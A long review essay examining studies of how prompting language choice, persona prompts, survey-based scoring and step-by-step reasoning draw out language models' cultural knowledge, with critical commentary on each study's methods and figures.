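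Other studies of stories find the same tendency. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports homogeneity and cultural stereotyping in 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 236 countries. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied how stories differ when only the nationality in the prompt changes. They had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell the stories apart.

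Removing 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary left text that was more alike across nationalities than the original stories and contained repeated sequences of several words. Bhatt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models put local names, places and objects into a shared plot. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the words that distinguished their stories were offensive on average. The models may hold little knowledge of how stories differ between cultures, or they may hold more than a one-line request brings out.

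In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) checked whether models had the knowledge their stories lacked. They recruited 108 people from 71 regions of India, who marked misrepresentations in 88 percent of 540 stories by six models. In an earlier pilot, a participant noticed that a GPT-4 story described khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

The researchers turned the marked errors into standalone questions. On average, models answered 76.9 percent correctly in English and 59.8 percent in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from failing to apply stored knowledge. The averages pool all the models, so they do not show that each model knew the fact behind its own mistake. The conclusion is still plausible, and it points to a limit of cultural prompting. The story prompts already named the culture, but the models failed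 to use much of what they could state when asked.

### Which language brings out the most?

The models in *TALES* also scored 17 points higher in English than in Indian languages on questions about India. One explanation is that the models have the knowledge but understand or express it less well in Hindi or Tamil. Another is that there was too little training text in those languages, so much of what the models know about India came from English. Two larger studies also found an advantage for English.

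Tonga and colleagues wanted to extract sequences of everyday actions instead of isolated facts. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about 65 subtopics of daily life, from breakfast to inheritance, in China, Indonesia, Japan, Egypt and England. Each statement linked one action to another, such as something the person needs to do beforehand or something others are likely to do next. Over three rounds, GPT-4o filled in intermediate steps and added later ones, and the researchers joined the statements into chains. They did this in English and in each country's own language, using Modern Standard Arabic for Egypt.

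Two native speakers per country judged a sample. They marked whether each statement was correct and specific to the country, and whether each chain was coherent. The table gives the percentage of positive judgments, with English first and the local language second.

| Country | Correct | Specific to the country | Coherent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9 / 85.2 | 80.8 / 59.1 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
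| Egypt | 89.2 / 82.8 | 56.9 / 13.4 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 88.3 / 83.4 | 72.7 / 55.9 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 81.0 / 70.7 | 40.0 / 42.1 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

Tonga and colleagues conclude that English produces more coherent chains, but their figures support this only for China and Egypt. Averaged over the four countries, coherence was about 70 percent in English and 72 percent in the local languages. Differences in chain length also complicate the comparison, because a longer chain has more places where an error can occur. For Japan, the English chains averaged 18 steps and the Japanese ones 4. English has a clearer advantage in correctness, where it led in all four countries, and in cultural specificity, where it led in three.

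GPT-4o also produced more chains for the five countries in English (27,649) than in the four local languages (6,571). *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, where Tonga is a doctoral researcher, favours the access explanation. It suggests that the model may know something about a culture but express it more reliably in English. Limited data in the local languages would explain the extraction results equally well.

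When the researchers gave the extracted statements to smaller models as examples, however, the local-language ones helped slightly more on multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of Arab culture rose from 49.3 percent to 53.6 percent with English statements and to 59.6 percent with Arabic ones. The local-language statements therefore contained useful material, even though the judges had rated them lower on most measures.

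Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, compared what models mention unprompted in 13 languages. Seven models wrote short texts about people from 19 countries and regions doing things such as having dinner or listening to music. GPT-4o-mini picked out the dishes, songs and other items, and the researchers matched them to Wikidata, a public database that often records where such things come from. They defined cultural specificity as the share of items that came from the same country or region as the person in the text.

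Naming the country usually raised this share, and English prompts gained the most for nearly all countries and models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to cultural cues in English, probably because English dominates their training data. But the size of a gain also depends on the starting point. In Llama 3, prompts in Turkish already produced many Turkish items without naming a country, so they had less room to improve than English prompts, which started with few.

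Models mentioned an average of 26.5 different items when writing about a country in its own language and 23.6 when writing in other languages, though there were many exceptions. In one extreme case, 499 of 500 English texts about an American and a book mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The study left out Hausa and Yoruba after open models produced text in them that was often unrelated to the prompt, so its results do not cover the languages that probably have the least training data.

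### Separating fluency from cultural knowledge

Both studies leave open whether English is better for cultural knowledge in particular or for almost everything. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Masked Advantage* by testing about 80 models on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions needed local knowledge and some did not. Those that did named the country in both the English and non-English versions.

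The researchers estimated each model's ability θ on a scale that allows for the difficulty *b* of each question, with the probability of a correct answer given by

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*))

They then compared three differences:

- Global gap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
- Local gap = θ(cultural questions, local language) − θ(cultural questions, English)
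- Knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average global gap was −1.22 and the local gap −0.27. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 23 percent chance in the local language if the question was general and 43 percent if it was cultural. Models did worse in Telugu and Nepali on both kinds of question, but by much less on cultural ones, which gives a knowledge gap of −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95.

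The knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language even without the correction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor results in a local language often come from weak command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge.

Translation could explain some of this. The general questions came from a set of translated tests. The cultural questions came from local exams and other regional sources, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones. Both effects would widen the knowledge gap even if models had no better access to cultural knowledge in the local language. Native speakers checked the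 English translations and the researchers kept only the good ones, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy across 14 languages was 36.4 percent when the questions were translated into English, 8.08 percent lower than with the original wording. The paper suggests that translation may lose cultural context. It is therefore hard to say that English generally brings out more cultural knowledge, because results depend on the material. English did better when GPT-4o wrote statements from scratch, while local languages often did better on questions that people first wrote in them.

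Prompting in the local language can change a model's answers but may not make them more accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results. Local-language prompts reduced errors modestly and made the estimates differ more between societies. In a check on four societies, these larger differences matched the surveys better for two models but not for the other two.

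For most languages in these studies, difficulty accessing knowledge probably explains a good part of the English advantage. Thin data may still be the underlying cause, since a model trained on little Telugu text will process Telugu poorly. But even that model may hold facts about Telugu culture, and better language training could make them easier to access.

The pattern looks different in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, where most models scored about as badly on culture in English as in Igbo, although five of the eight wrote significantly worse in Igbo. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored better on culture in Igbo. If weak command of Igbo were hiding the knowledge, the models should have scored better on culture in English. Most did not, which is what the data claim predicts, although such a small test could miss a modest difference.

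## Prompts that ask a model to answer as a country's people would

A question about the colour of pumpkins in Japan has one right answer, but Japanese people disagree about how important religion is, and a survey can only record what share of them gives each answer. For values and opinions, the latency assumption is therefore that asking a model to answer as a Japanese person will bring out a fair estimate of those shares.

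Researchers usually check the answers against the World Values Survey, an international project that has asked people about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The main alternative is the Values Survey Module, a 24-question form by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He developed it from surveys of staff at a large international company, and some of its questions, such as how often the respondent feels nervous, hardly suit a model.

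### How the scoring works

The simplest method compares a model with one respondent at a time. For *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, researchers described real respondents to a model by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, then asked it the same survey questions. On a question with *n* ordered options, the score is

1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (*n* − 1)

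If the person chose 1 on a four-point scale and the model chooses 2, the score is 0.67. A stricter version gives credit only for an exact match. Even a model with complete information about Egyptian opinion would fall well short of a perfect score, because people who share all six traits still disagree.

A second method compares whole countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a map with two axes, which researchers can calculate from ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and equality. Researchers put the ten questions to a model, convert its answers into a position on the map and measure the straight-line distance to the country's position:

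*d* = √((*x*_model − *x*_country)² + (*y*_model − *y*_country)²)

Hofstede's form produces six scores, each from four questions. With *m*4 as the average answer to question 4, the formula for individualism is

individualism = 35(*m*4 − *m*1) + 35(*m*9 − *m*6) + *C*

The published country scores include a constant *C* whose value nobody has reported. Researchers have to choose their own value, so the distance between a model and a country depends partly on that choice. Because of the multipliers, a change of less than half a point in the average answer to one question can also move the score by 15.

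Both the map and Hofstede's scores use averages. If half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, the same as if people had split evenly between 5 and 6. A model could match that average even if it held no information about the country's deep division.

### Early tests

The respondent-by-respondent study matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans who had the same traits apart from region. All four models came closer to the Americans' answers, with an average score of 59 percent against 47 for the Egyptians. Asking in Arabic raised GPT-3.5's score for Egypt from 47.1 to 50.2 but lowered that of LLaMA-2-Chat, a model trained mainly on English text, from 48.0 to 44.7.

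AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English text, scored 49.5 in Arabic. The extra text achieved what an Arabic prompt alone could not, which may support the data claim, though much of the gain may have come from better Arabic and not from new knowledge of Egyptian opinion. When the researchers asked in English, AceGPT-Chat scored slightly lower for Egypt than the original model and did better only on exact matches.

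The same study introduced anthropological prompting, which tells a model to reason as an anthropologist would about the person's circumstances, cultural context and point of view before answering. It raised GPT-3.5's score for Egypt slightly, from 48.3 to 51.0, and narrowed the differences between social classes. This counts as elicitation because the prompt contained no facts about Egyptian opinion.

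Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a simpler prompt and far more countries. They told the model it was an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories in turn. An updated version of the paper covers five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o. Without a country in the prompt, all five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance to the countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71 percent of them.

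The average combines very different results. When the prompt named the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The model seems to associate Finland with something that does not match what Finns say in surveys, since naming the country should have changed little if the model knew nothing about it.

### Better prompts and newer models

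Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether a better prompt could bring a model closer to the survey than a plain one does, using the same map and five open models. They used software that tunes a prompt automatically. One model proposes new wordings, the target model answers the ten questions under each, and the software keeps the wording that brings the answers closest to the survey for a training set of countries. The researchers then measured the distance for countries they had left out of the tuning.

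| Average distance from the survey | No country named | "You are a citizen of…" | Best-performing tuning setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Tuning helped four of the five models and made Llama 3.3 worse. Llama 4's distance fell by more than half compared with the plain prompt, so a poor result with one wording can badly underestimate what a model can do. Answers for some countries remained far from the survey position, and some prompts improved the average but made the results for particular countries worse.

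The test countries weren't used in the tuning, so these gains came from elicitation, but they don't necessarily reflect knowledge of each country. All five models start far towards the self-expression end of the map, so a general instruction to sound less liberal would bring them closer to most countries. Comparing the results with a model that gave every country the same, better-centred answer would show how much of the gain is specific to each country.

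Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used Hofstede's form to test eight models on China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. For each country, they added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's. Naming the country reduced the total across all six countries for seven of the models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total, for example, fell from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1's total rose by more than a quarter, as the model moved further from five of the six countries.

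Across the eight models, the total distance fell by 22 percent for India and 19 percent for Japan, but rose by 14 percent for France and 4 percent for Iran. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to those from the United States than to those from France. This may be because the models hold general knowledge about Western countries but little about how France differs from the United States.

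In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté combined both questionnaires. They put 63 items to ten models in 11 languages, each standing for one country or region, and collected 332,640 answers. They then checked whether the models' scores rose and fell across countries in the same way as people's scores, which avoids the problem of Hofstede's missing constants. The table gives the average correlation for four of Hofstede's six scores, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship.

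| Hofstede score | Local language, no country | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming the country did, but naming the country did more to align them with people's answers. Similarly, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that shifts in models' political answers across 16 languages did not correlate significantly with the World Values Survey on any of 11 topics. With so few languages, though, the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

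Even when prompts named the country, the ten models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models also understated some differences between countries. People's average acceptance of homosexuality varies greatly by country, but the models gave high ratings in most settings. When prompts named the country in English, the models' ratings varied about half as much as people's.

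### Three assumptions under test

All these studies assume that a model's answers to a questionnaire measure something fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind such work and tested each:

- Stability: a model's cultural leanings belong to the model and are not a product of how the test is designed.
- Extrapolability: if a model matches a culture on a few issues, it will match that culture on others.
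- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's perspective.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, with the randomness setting at zero in most experiments.

To test whether the models' answers were stable, the researchers took 180 four-point questions with survey answers from 15 countries, such as "How important is religion in your life?" They either reversed the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects what the question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighboring options. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

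The researchers also looked for preferences in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Their preferences shifted when the researchers asked for separate ratings instead of a comparison, changed the number of points on the scale or asked for reasons before the rating. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach also shifted preferences on some dimensions. The role change is less trivial than the others, since an applicant and a manager may reasonably want different things from a letter.

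Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found more stable answers in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*. They varied the order of the questions, among other things, and models still expressed fairly consistent values as long as the language stayed the same. But reordering questions is probably a milder test than reversing the answer scale.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and grouped the countries with similar scores, then repeated the grouping with only some of the six scores. With one or two scores, the groups matched the full version little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result reflects culture as much as it reflects the models. In both model and human answers, agreement with a country on individualism is a poor guide to agreement on other values.

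### Steering towards a country

Steerability matters most for the latency assumption. Khan and colleagues asked each model to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries, and compared two average distances:

ratio = distance between models and people / distance between people in different countries

A ratio above 1 means that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model answering as someone from that country. The ratio was 6.14 with a hand-written prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions and people's answers to them. Even the best single model had a ratio of 1.38 with the tuned prompt.

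The ratio of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If countries' average answers typically differ by about 0.114 or more, that ratio would put the models at least 0.7 away from people on a scale with a range of 1. National averages usually lie well inside the scale, so a gap that large is barely possible. The 1.94 is more plausible, but part of it may come from the answer format. If the human figures are averages, a model that must choose one of four options will usually differ slightly from them, even if it always picks the nearest option.

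This study and the one by Eren and colleagues tuned their prompts with the same optimiser, but Khan and colleagues reported failure, while Eren and colleagues reported mostly improvement. Scoring probably explains some of the difference. Khan and colleagues counted the error on every question, while the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model can therefore land near a country on the map and still get many questions wrong.

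Khan and colleagues also showed that a single design choice can change a model's answers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had earlier forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people from two countries, and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. Without that option, it again ranked the countries. Khan and colleagues accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases, and they do not conclude that such evaluations are worthless.

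### Noise, stereotype or knowledge?

Unstable answers make reported failures as doubtful as reported successes. In Luther and Brown's study, telling GPT-5 to answer as an American reduced its distance from the United States from 87.1 to 82.8. That improvement could come from a change of about an eighth of a point in the average answer to one question. Llama 3.1's apparent failure might also look different if the answer options were reversed. When the prompt named no country, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 both came closest to Iran, but few people would take this as evidence that they had absorbed Iranian values.

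The "no country" condition is an unreliable baseline. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models given no perspective sometimes answered as a person and sometimes as a machine. GPT-4 rated leisure either "very important" or "not at all important", giving the second rating on the grounds that an AI doesn't need leisure. The researchers dropped these prompts from most of their analysis. In studies that keep them, some of the gain from naming a country may come from telling the model to answer as a human.

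Large shifts that recur across studies are stronger evidence. When prompted to answer as Jordanians would, GPT-4o shifted its answers 3.7 units in the right direction and GPT-OSS 120B shifted its answers 4.3. Different researchers ran the two tests with different prompts, so the models clearly associate something with Jordan. But Jordan lies far from the models' default position, so a crude rule that religious countries give traditional answers would account for much of the shift.

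Some of the models' answers suggest stereotypes. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person would, Gemini wrote about leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Like the stereotyped stories that models write when a prompt names a country, these replies show that the model responds to the name, but not that it knows what people there think. A stereotype can give a roughly correct average, so better evidence of knowledge would come from cases where the stereotype gives the wrong answer, such as differences between neighbouring countries or changes within one country over time.

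### Asking for shares instead of a role

Someone who holds the latency assumption can reply that role-play is a poor way to ask, because one imaginary citizen's answer cannot show how a population divides, even if the model knows. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 what share of a country's people would choose each option. They used the ten map questions and 40 countries, repeated each query ten times and averaged the results.

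When the prompt named no country, the models' average distance from the latest survey was between 0.49 and 0.62. Naming the country reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.24. A model that placed every country at the centre of the map would be 0.40 away on average. The newer models did much better than that, which means they can tell countries apart and are not just applying the same correction to all of them. These distances are in different units from those in the earlier map studies, so they can't be compared.

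This is the best evidence that models hold usable knowledge of national values and that a country's name is enough to bring it out. It does not show whether the improvement on earlier studies came from better models or from asking for shares. The format may be less sensitive to wording. According to Daryani and colleagues, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found correlations above 0.96 between models' shares for original and reworded prompts. Reversing the answer options would be a harder test. The survey's results are also public, so the models may be recalling published figures rather than estimating opinion from what people write. That would still be latent knowledge, but it might not extend to questions that no survey has covered.

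The models gave full distributions of answers, but the comparison with the survey also used averages, so it doesn't show whether those distributions match how divided each country is. Four of the five least accurate countries were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Daryani and colleagues note that most of these have plenty of text online, so the amount of text alone may not explain the errors.

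The models were more clearly weak at tracking change over time. On average, their answers for a country best matched a survey from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and naming the year made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured between 45 and 68 percent of the movement. In six other countries, values had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. These errors could come from a fixed image of each country or from gaps in the training text. The models may also have knowledge of past opinion that, as Daryani and colleagues point out, a prompt naming the year does not bring out.

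## Step-by-step reasoning before answering

Researchers can also leave the question unchanged and ask the model to reason before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, and Gekhman and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms. Writing more text gives the model more computation, regardless of the content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. For example, a model choosing a gift for a Chinese friend might list what several colours stand for and then recognise that a green hat would be a bad choice. Calderon and colleagues found that, for Wikipedia facts, reasoning mostly recovered what the model had already encoded, so it should help least with customs the model never learned.

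Reasoning might also help the model connect separate pieces of information. For example, a conversation may indicate that the user is French, and the model may have stored that people in France use Celsius, but it has to combine the two to give a temperature in the right unit.

### Choosing the user's units

Yisong Miao, Jian Zhu and Vered Shwartz tested this with CAPRI, the dataset they built for *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. CAPRI contains 4,992 conversations in English with users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each conversation ends with a question about an image. In 3,672 conversations, the answer needs a unit of measurement or a currency, and the researchers graded only whether that unit or currency suited the user.

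In the paper's illustration, a user asks what temperature to set an oven to. The model should answer "40 °C" if the user seems to be French and "104 °F" if the user seems to be American. Both are the same temperature, so the choice depends only on the user's apparent nationality.

The conversations come in six versions, with increasingly strong cues to the user's background. For a French user asking about a thermometer, they look like this:

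| Version | What the model sees before the question |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Neutral | A conversation with no cultural cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the user's name, Antoine |
| Two cues | The conversation up to a French-style phone number |
| Full | The whole conversation with both cues |
| Stated | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

The researchers asked the models to infer the user's country, and separately to answer the question. Ideally the second task would make use of the first. If *X* is the conversation, *B* the user's background and *y* the answer, then (leaving out the image)

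*P*(*y* | *X*) = Σ_B *P*(*y* | *X*, *B*) × *P*(*B* | *X*)

Suppose that, based on the cues, a model assigns an 80 percent probability to the user being French and 20 percent to the user being American. If it always uses Celsius for French users and Fahrenheit for Americans, it should give "40 °C" a probability of 80 percent and the Fahrenheit answer 20 percent.

The models did not combine the two steps this well. Without cues, they almost never named the right country, but they chose the right unit 30 to 60 percent of the time. With one cue, they named the right country about 80 percent of the time, but their accuracy on units rose much less. With two cues, they almost always named the right country but were still less accurate on units, even though the prompt told them to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background. Human annotators playing the chatbot chose the right unit 91 percent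 of the time when the user came from a country where the annotator had lived.

Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama, which suggests that most of the models had learned the conventions. The gap also narrowed when the models reasoned without any guidance about culture, and narrowed much more when the prompt included an instruction to infer the user's background first. That instruction adds no facts, so it elicits knowledge the models already had. With it, the best reasoning model in each family chose the right unit at least as often as it inferred the right country.

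The instruction worked much better in large models. It left little gap between accuracy at inferring the country and accuracy at choosing the unit in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but a much larger one in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models.

Their written reasoning helps explain why. Miao and colleagues counted how often a model explicitly linked the user's country to a unit with a word such as "so" or "therefore". With the guided prompt, the smallest Gemma 4 model did this in 3 percent of cases, the next size up in 37 percent and the 31B model in 93 percent. The count misses links made without such a word, so the low figures are probably underestimates. Even so, small models often seem to infer the country but not use it to choose the unit.

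### How much the unit test can show

Units are among the best-documented conventions. CAPRI therefore tests whether models apply common knowledge, and its results may not carry over to customs that few people have written about. The researchers also never asked the models directly which units each country uses, so some of the small models' remaining errors could come from missing knowledge.

The answer key also favours metric units. Under its rules, a model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74 percent of the conversations, so a fairly high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model used the cues. The starting scores of 30 to 60 percent are lower than this, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the models mostly chose metric units and dollars when given no cues. Results for American users and for prices would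 be more informative than the average.

Prices show how strong a default can be. Without any history, Gemini gave every price in dollars. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL 32B identified the country easily, but still answered in dollars 29 percent of the time without any history and 5 percent with both cues. They also searched a large body of web text and found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies they checked combined. But frequency doesn't explain every default, because imperial units of speed were more common than metric ones in the same text.

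The other 1,320 conversations, about words such as "evening" or "some", have no single right answer. Guided reasoning made the models' answers differ more between countries, but that does not necessarily make them better. In Gemini's direct answers about clock images, one cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model had reacted to the cue without giving an answer specific to the culture.

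### When the knowledge is less common

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar knowledge and got a less encouraging result. The model is given two statements and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it could be either true or false. In one item, the first statement is that Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second is that he bought a bedding item. The second contradicts the first because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

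The test has 2,160 items about eight Southeast Asian countries, each in English and a local language. GPT-5.2 wrote them from Wikipedia topics, and native speakers reviewed them. The hard set contains 717 items that GPT-5.2 rewrote because earlier versions were too easy for two simpler classifiers.

The researchers compared several prompts on two models. The table gives Gemma 3 27B's scores out of 100, first for the local languages and then for English.

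| Prompt | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 87.2 / 87.1 | 76.9 / 76.5 |
| With cultural persona | 87.1 / 87.9 | 76.4 / 76.0 |
| With persona and topic summary | 90.0 / 91.5 | 77.6 / 78.2 |
| With persona and reasoning | 84.6 / 86.1 | 75.7 / 76.2 |
| With persona, topic summary and reasoning | 86.7 / 88.2 | 76.0 / 78.2 |

The cultural persona, which names the culture, had little effect on the scores. Adding a topic summary helped most, while asking for reasoning lowered most scores. A version of Gemma with extra training on Southeast Asian material had similar results.

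Chomphooyod and colleagues describe their prompts as a way to elicit latent knowledge. But the summaries they add to the prompt seem to be the same Wikipedia-based texts that GPT-5.2 used to write the items. Adding them is closer to supplying knowledge than eliciting it, so the better scores are weak evidence of what the model remembered. A better test would be to have the model write its own summary first. If that helped as much, the model probably had the knowledge already.

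### Why reasoning lowered the scores

The models labeled more statement pairs neutral when they reasoned first. In English, the Southeast Asian version of Gemma labeled 145 contradictions neutral without reasoning and 214 with it. Chomphooyod and colleagues found that the model compared the wording of the two statements too literally and treated small differences as a sign that information was missing.

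Some of these may not be clear mistakes. In one example, the researchers wanted the model to infer that people in Thailand would be very unlikely to wear scout uniforms to a Sunday ordination ceremony. But an event can be unlikely without contradicting the first statement, so "neutral" is defensible under the paper's definition. Reasoning may have made the model stricter about logic as well as less attentive to culture.

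The researchers conclude that the test depends more on cultural knowledge than on general reasoning. Results on the normal set support this, where topic summaries raised scores by about 3 points in the local languages and 4 in English. On the hard set, which should depend more on culture, the summaries added less than 2 points. Either the summaries often lacked the fact the model needed, or many of the hard items were difficult for other reasons.

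Extra training on Southeast Asian material gave similarly mixed results. It raised an 8B Qwen model's scores on the hard set by about 5 points, but Gemma's by less than 1. When a model fails an item in both languages, the researchers attribute the failure to missing cultural knowledge. Their conclusion is plausible, but the model may instead have failed to recall what it knows, or the item's label may be disputable, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

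### Answers that run out of room

A low score with reasoning can also be an artefact of the test settings. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,095 questions about what people in culturally varied images were thinking or feeling. InternVL 3.5 8B scored 88.2 percent when it answered at once and 31.9 percent when it reasoned first. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 93.9 to 39.2 percent.

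The researchers had limited each reply to 256 tokens, and the models often ran out of tokens before answering. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the scores rose to 92.0 and 90.7 percent. Nearly all of the apparent collapse therefore came from the limit, and reasoning itself helped InternVL slightly and hurt Qwen slightly.

This is unlikely to explain the *SEA-NLI* result, because many of the extra errors were complete but wrong answers. Miao and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens for reasoning and found that models rarely exceeded this limit, and only when stuck in a loop.

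Another weakness of the image questions is that Qwen2.5-VL scored between 90 and 95 percent without the images. Al Nazi and colleagues suggest that it could often guess the answer by choosing the most positive description. When a model can score this high by guessing, reasoning can raise its score only slightly, whatever the model knows about the culture.

### Thinking in the culture's own language

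Reasoning models mostly think in English or Chinese, whatever culture the question concerns. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose a language for each question and tried to do so without teaching them new facts. They did this in two stages:

1. A model answered 200 general questions and translated its own reasoning into 30 languages. The researchers trained it on these translations so that it could think in whichever language they specified.
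2. The model answered 4,413 questions about 45 countries and regions, thinking once in English and once in a language associated with the culture. GPT-5-mini scored how well each answer reflected the relevant cultural knowledge. The researchers dropped ties and trained the original model on the better attempts.

The table gives average scores on the English questions of CulturalBench, with thinking switched off and on.

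| Model | Original, off | Original, on | x1, off | x1, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.6 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0 | 57.2 | 51.1 | 60.9 |

Thinking added 2 to 3 points in the original Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the new training added another 0.7 to 3.3 points. On FORK, a test of food customs, it added 0.7 to 4.4 points across all five models.

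The language a model thinks in may not be the main cause of the improvement. The 7B DeepSeek model gained 15 points with thinking off and 10 with it on, so thinking in another language was not necessary for much of its gain. GPT-5-mini was also given the correct cultural knowledge when it scored the attempts, so the training taught the models which of their own answers were better. Training on the better of two English attempts would show how much the choice of language adds.

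### Fewer facts, better chosen

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini identify the cultural facts that each model recalled while thinking. The new models recalled fewer facts per answer, but a larger share of them were accurate. For Qwen3-14B, the number of facts fell from 3.35 to 2.77 and accuracy rose from 49.1 to 55.3 percent. For the 32B model, the number fell from 3.56 to 3.00 and accuracy rose from 45.8 to 56.7 percent, a gain of 10.9 points, although the paper gives it as 7.9.

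A fact counted as accurate if GPT-5-mini judged it decisive for reaching the correct answer, so a true but unhelpful fact would count as inaccurate. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.6 decisive facts per answer for each original Qwen3 model and between 1.4 and 1.7 for the new ones. The new models therefore seem to have left out unhelpful facts without recalling many more decisive ones.

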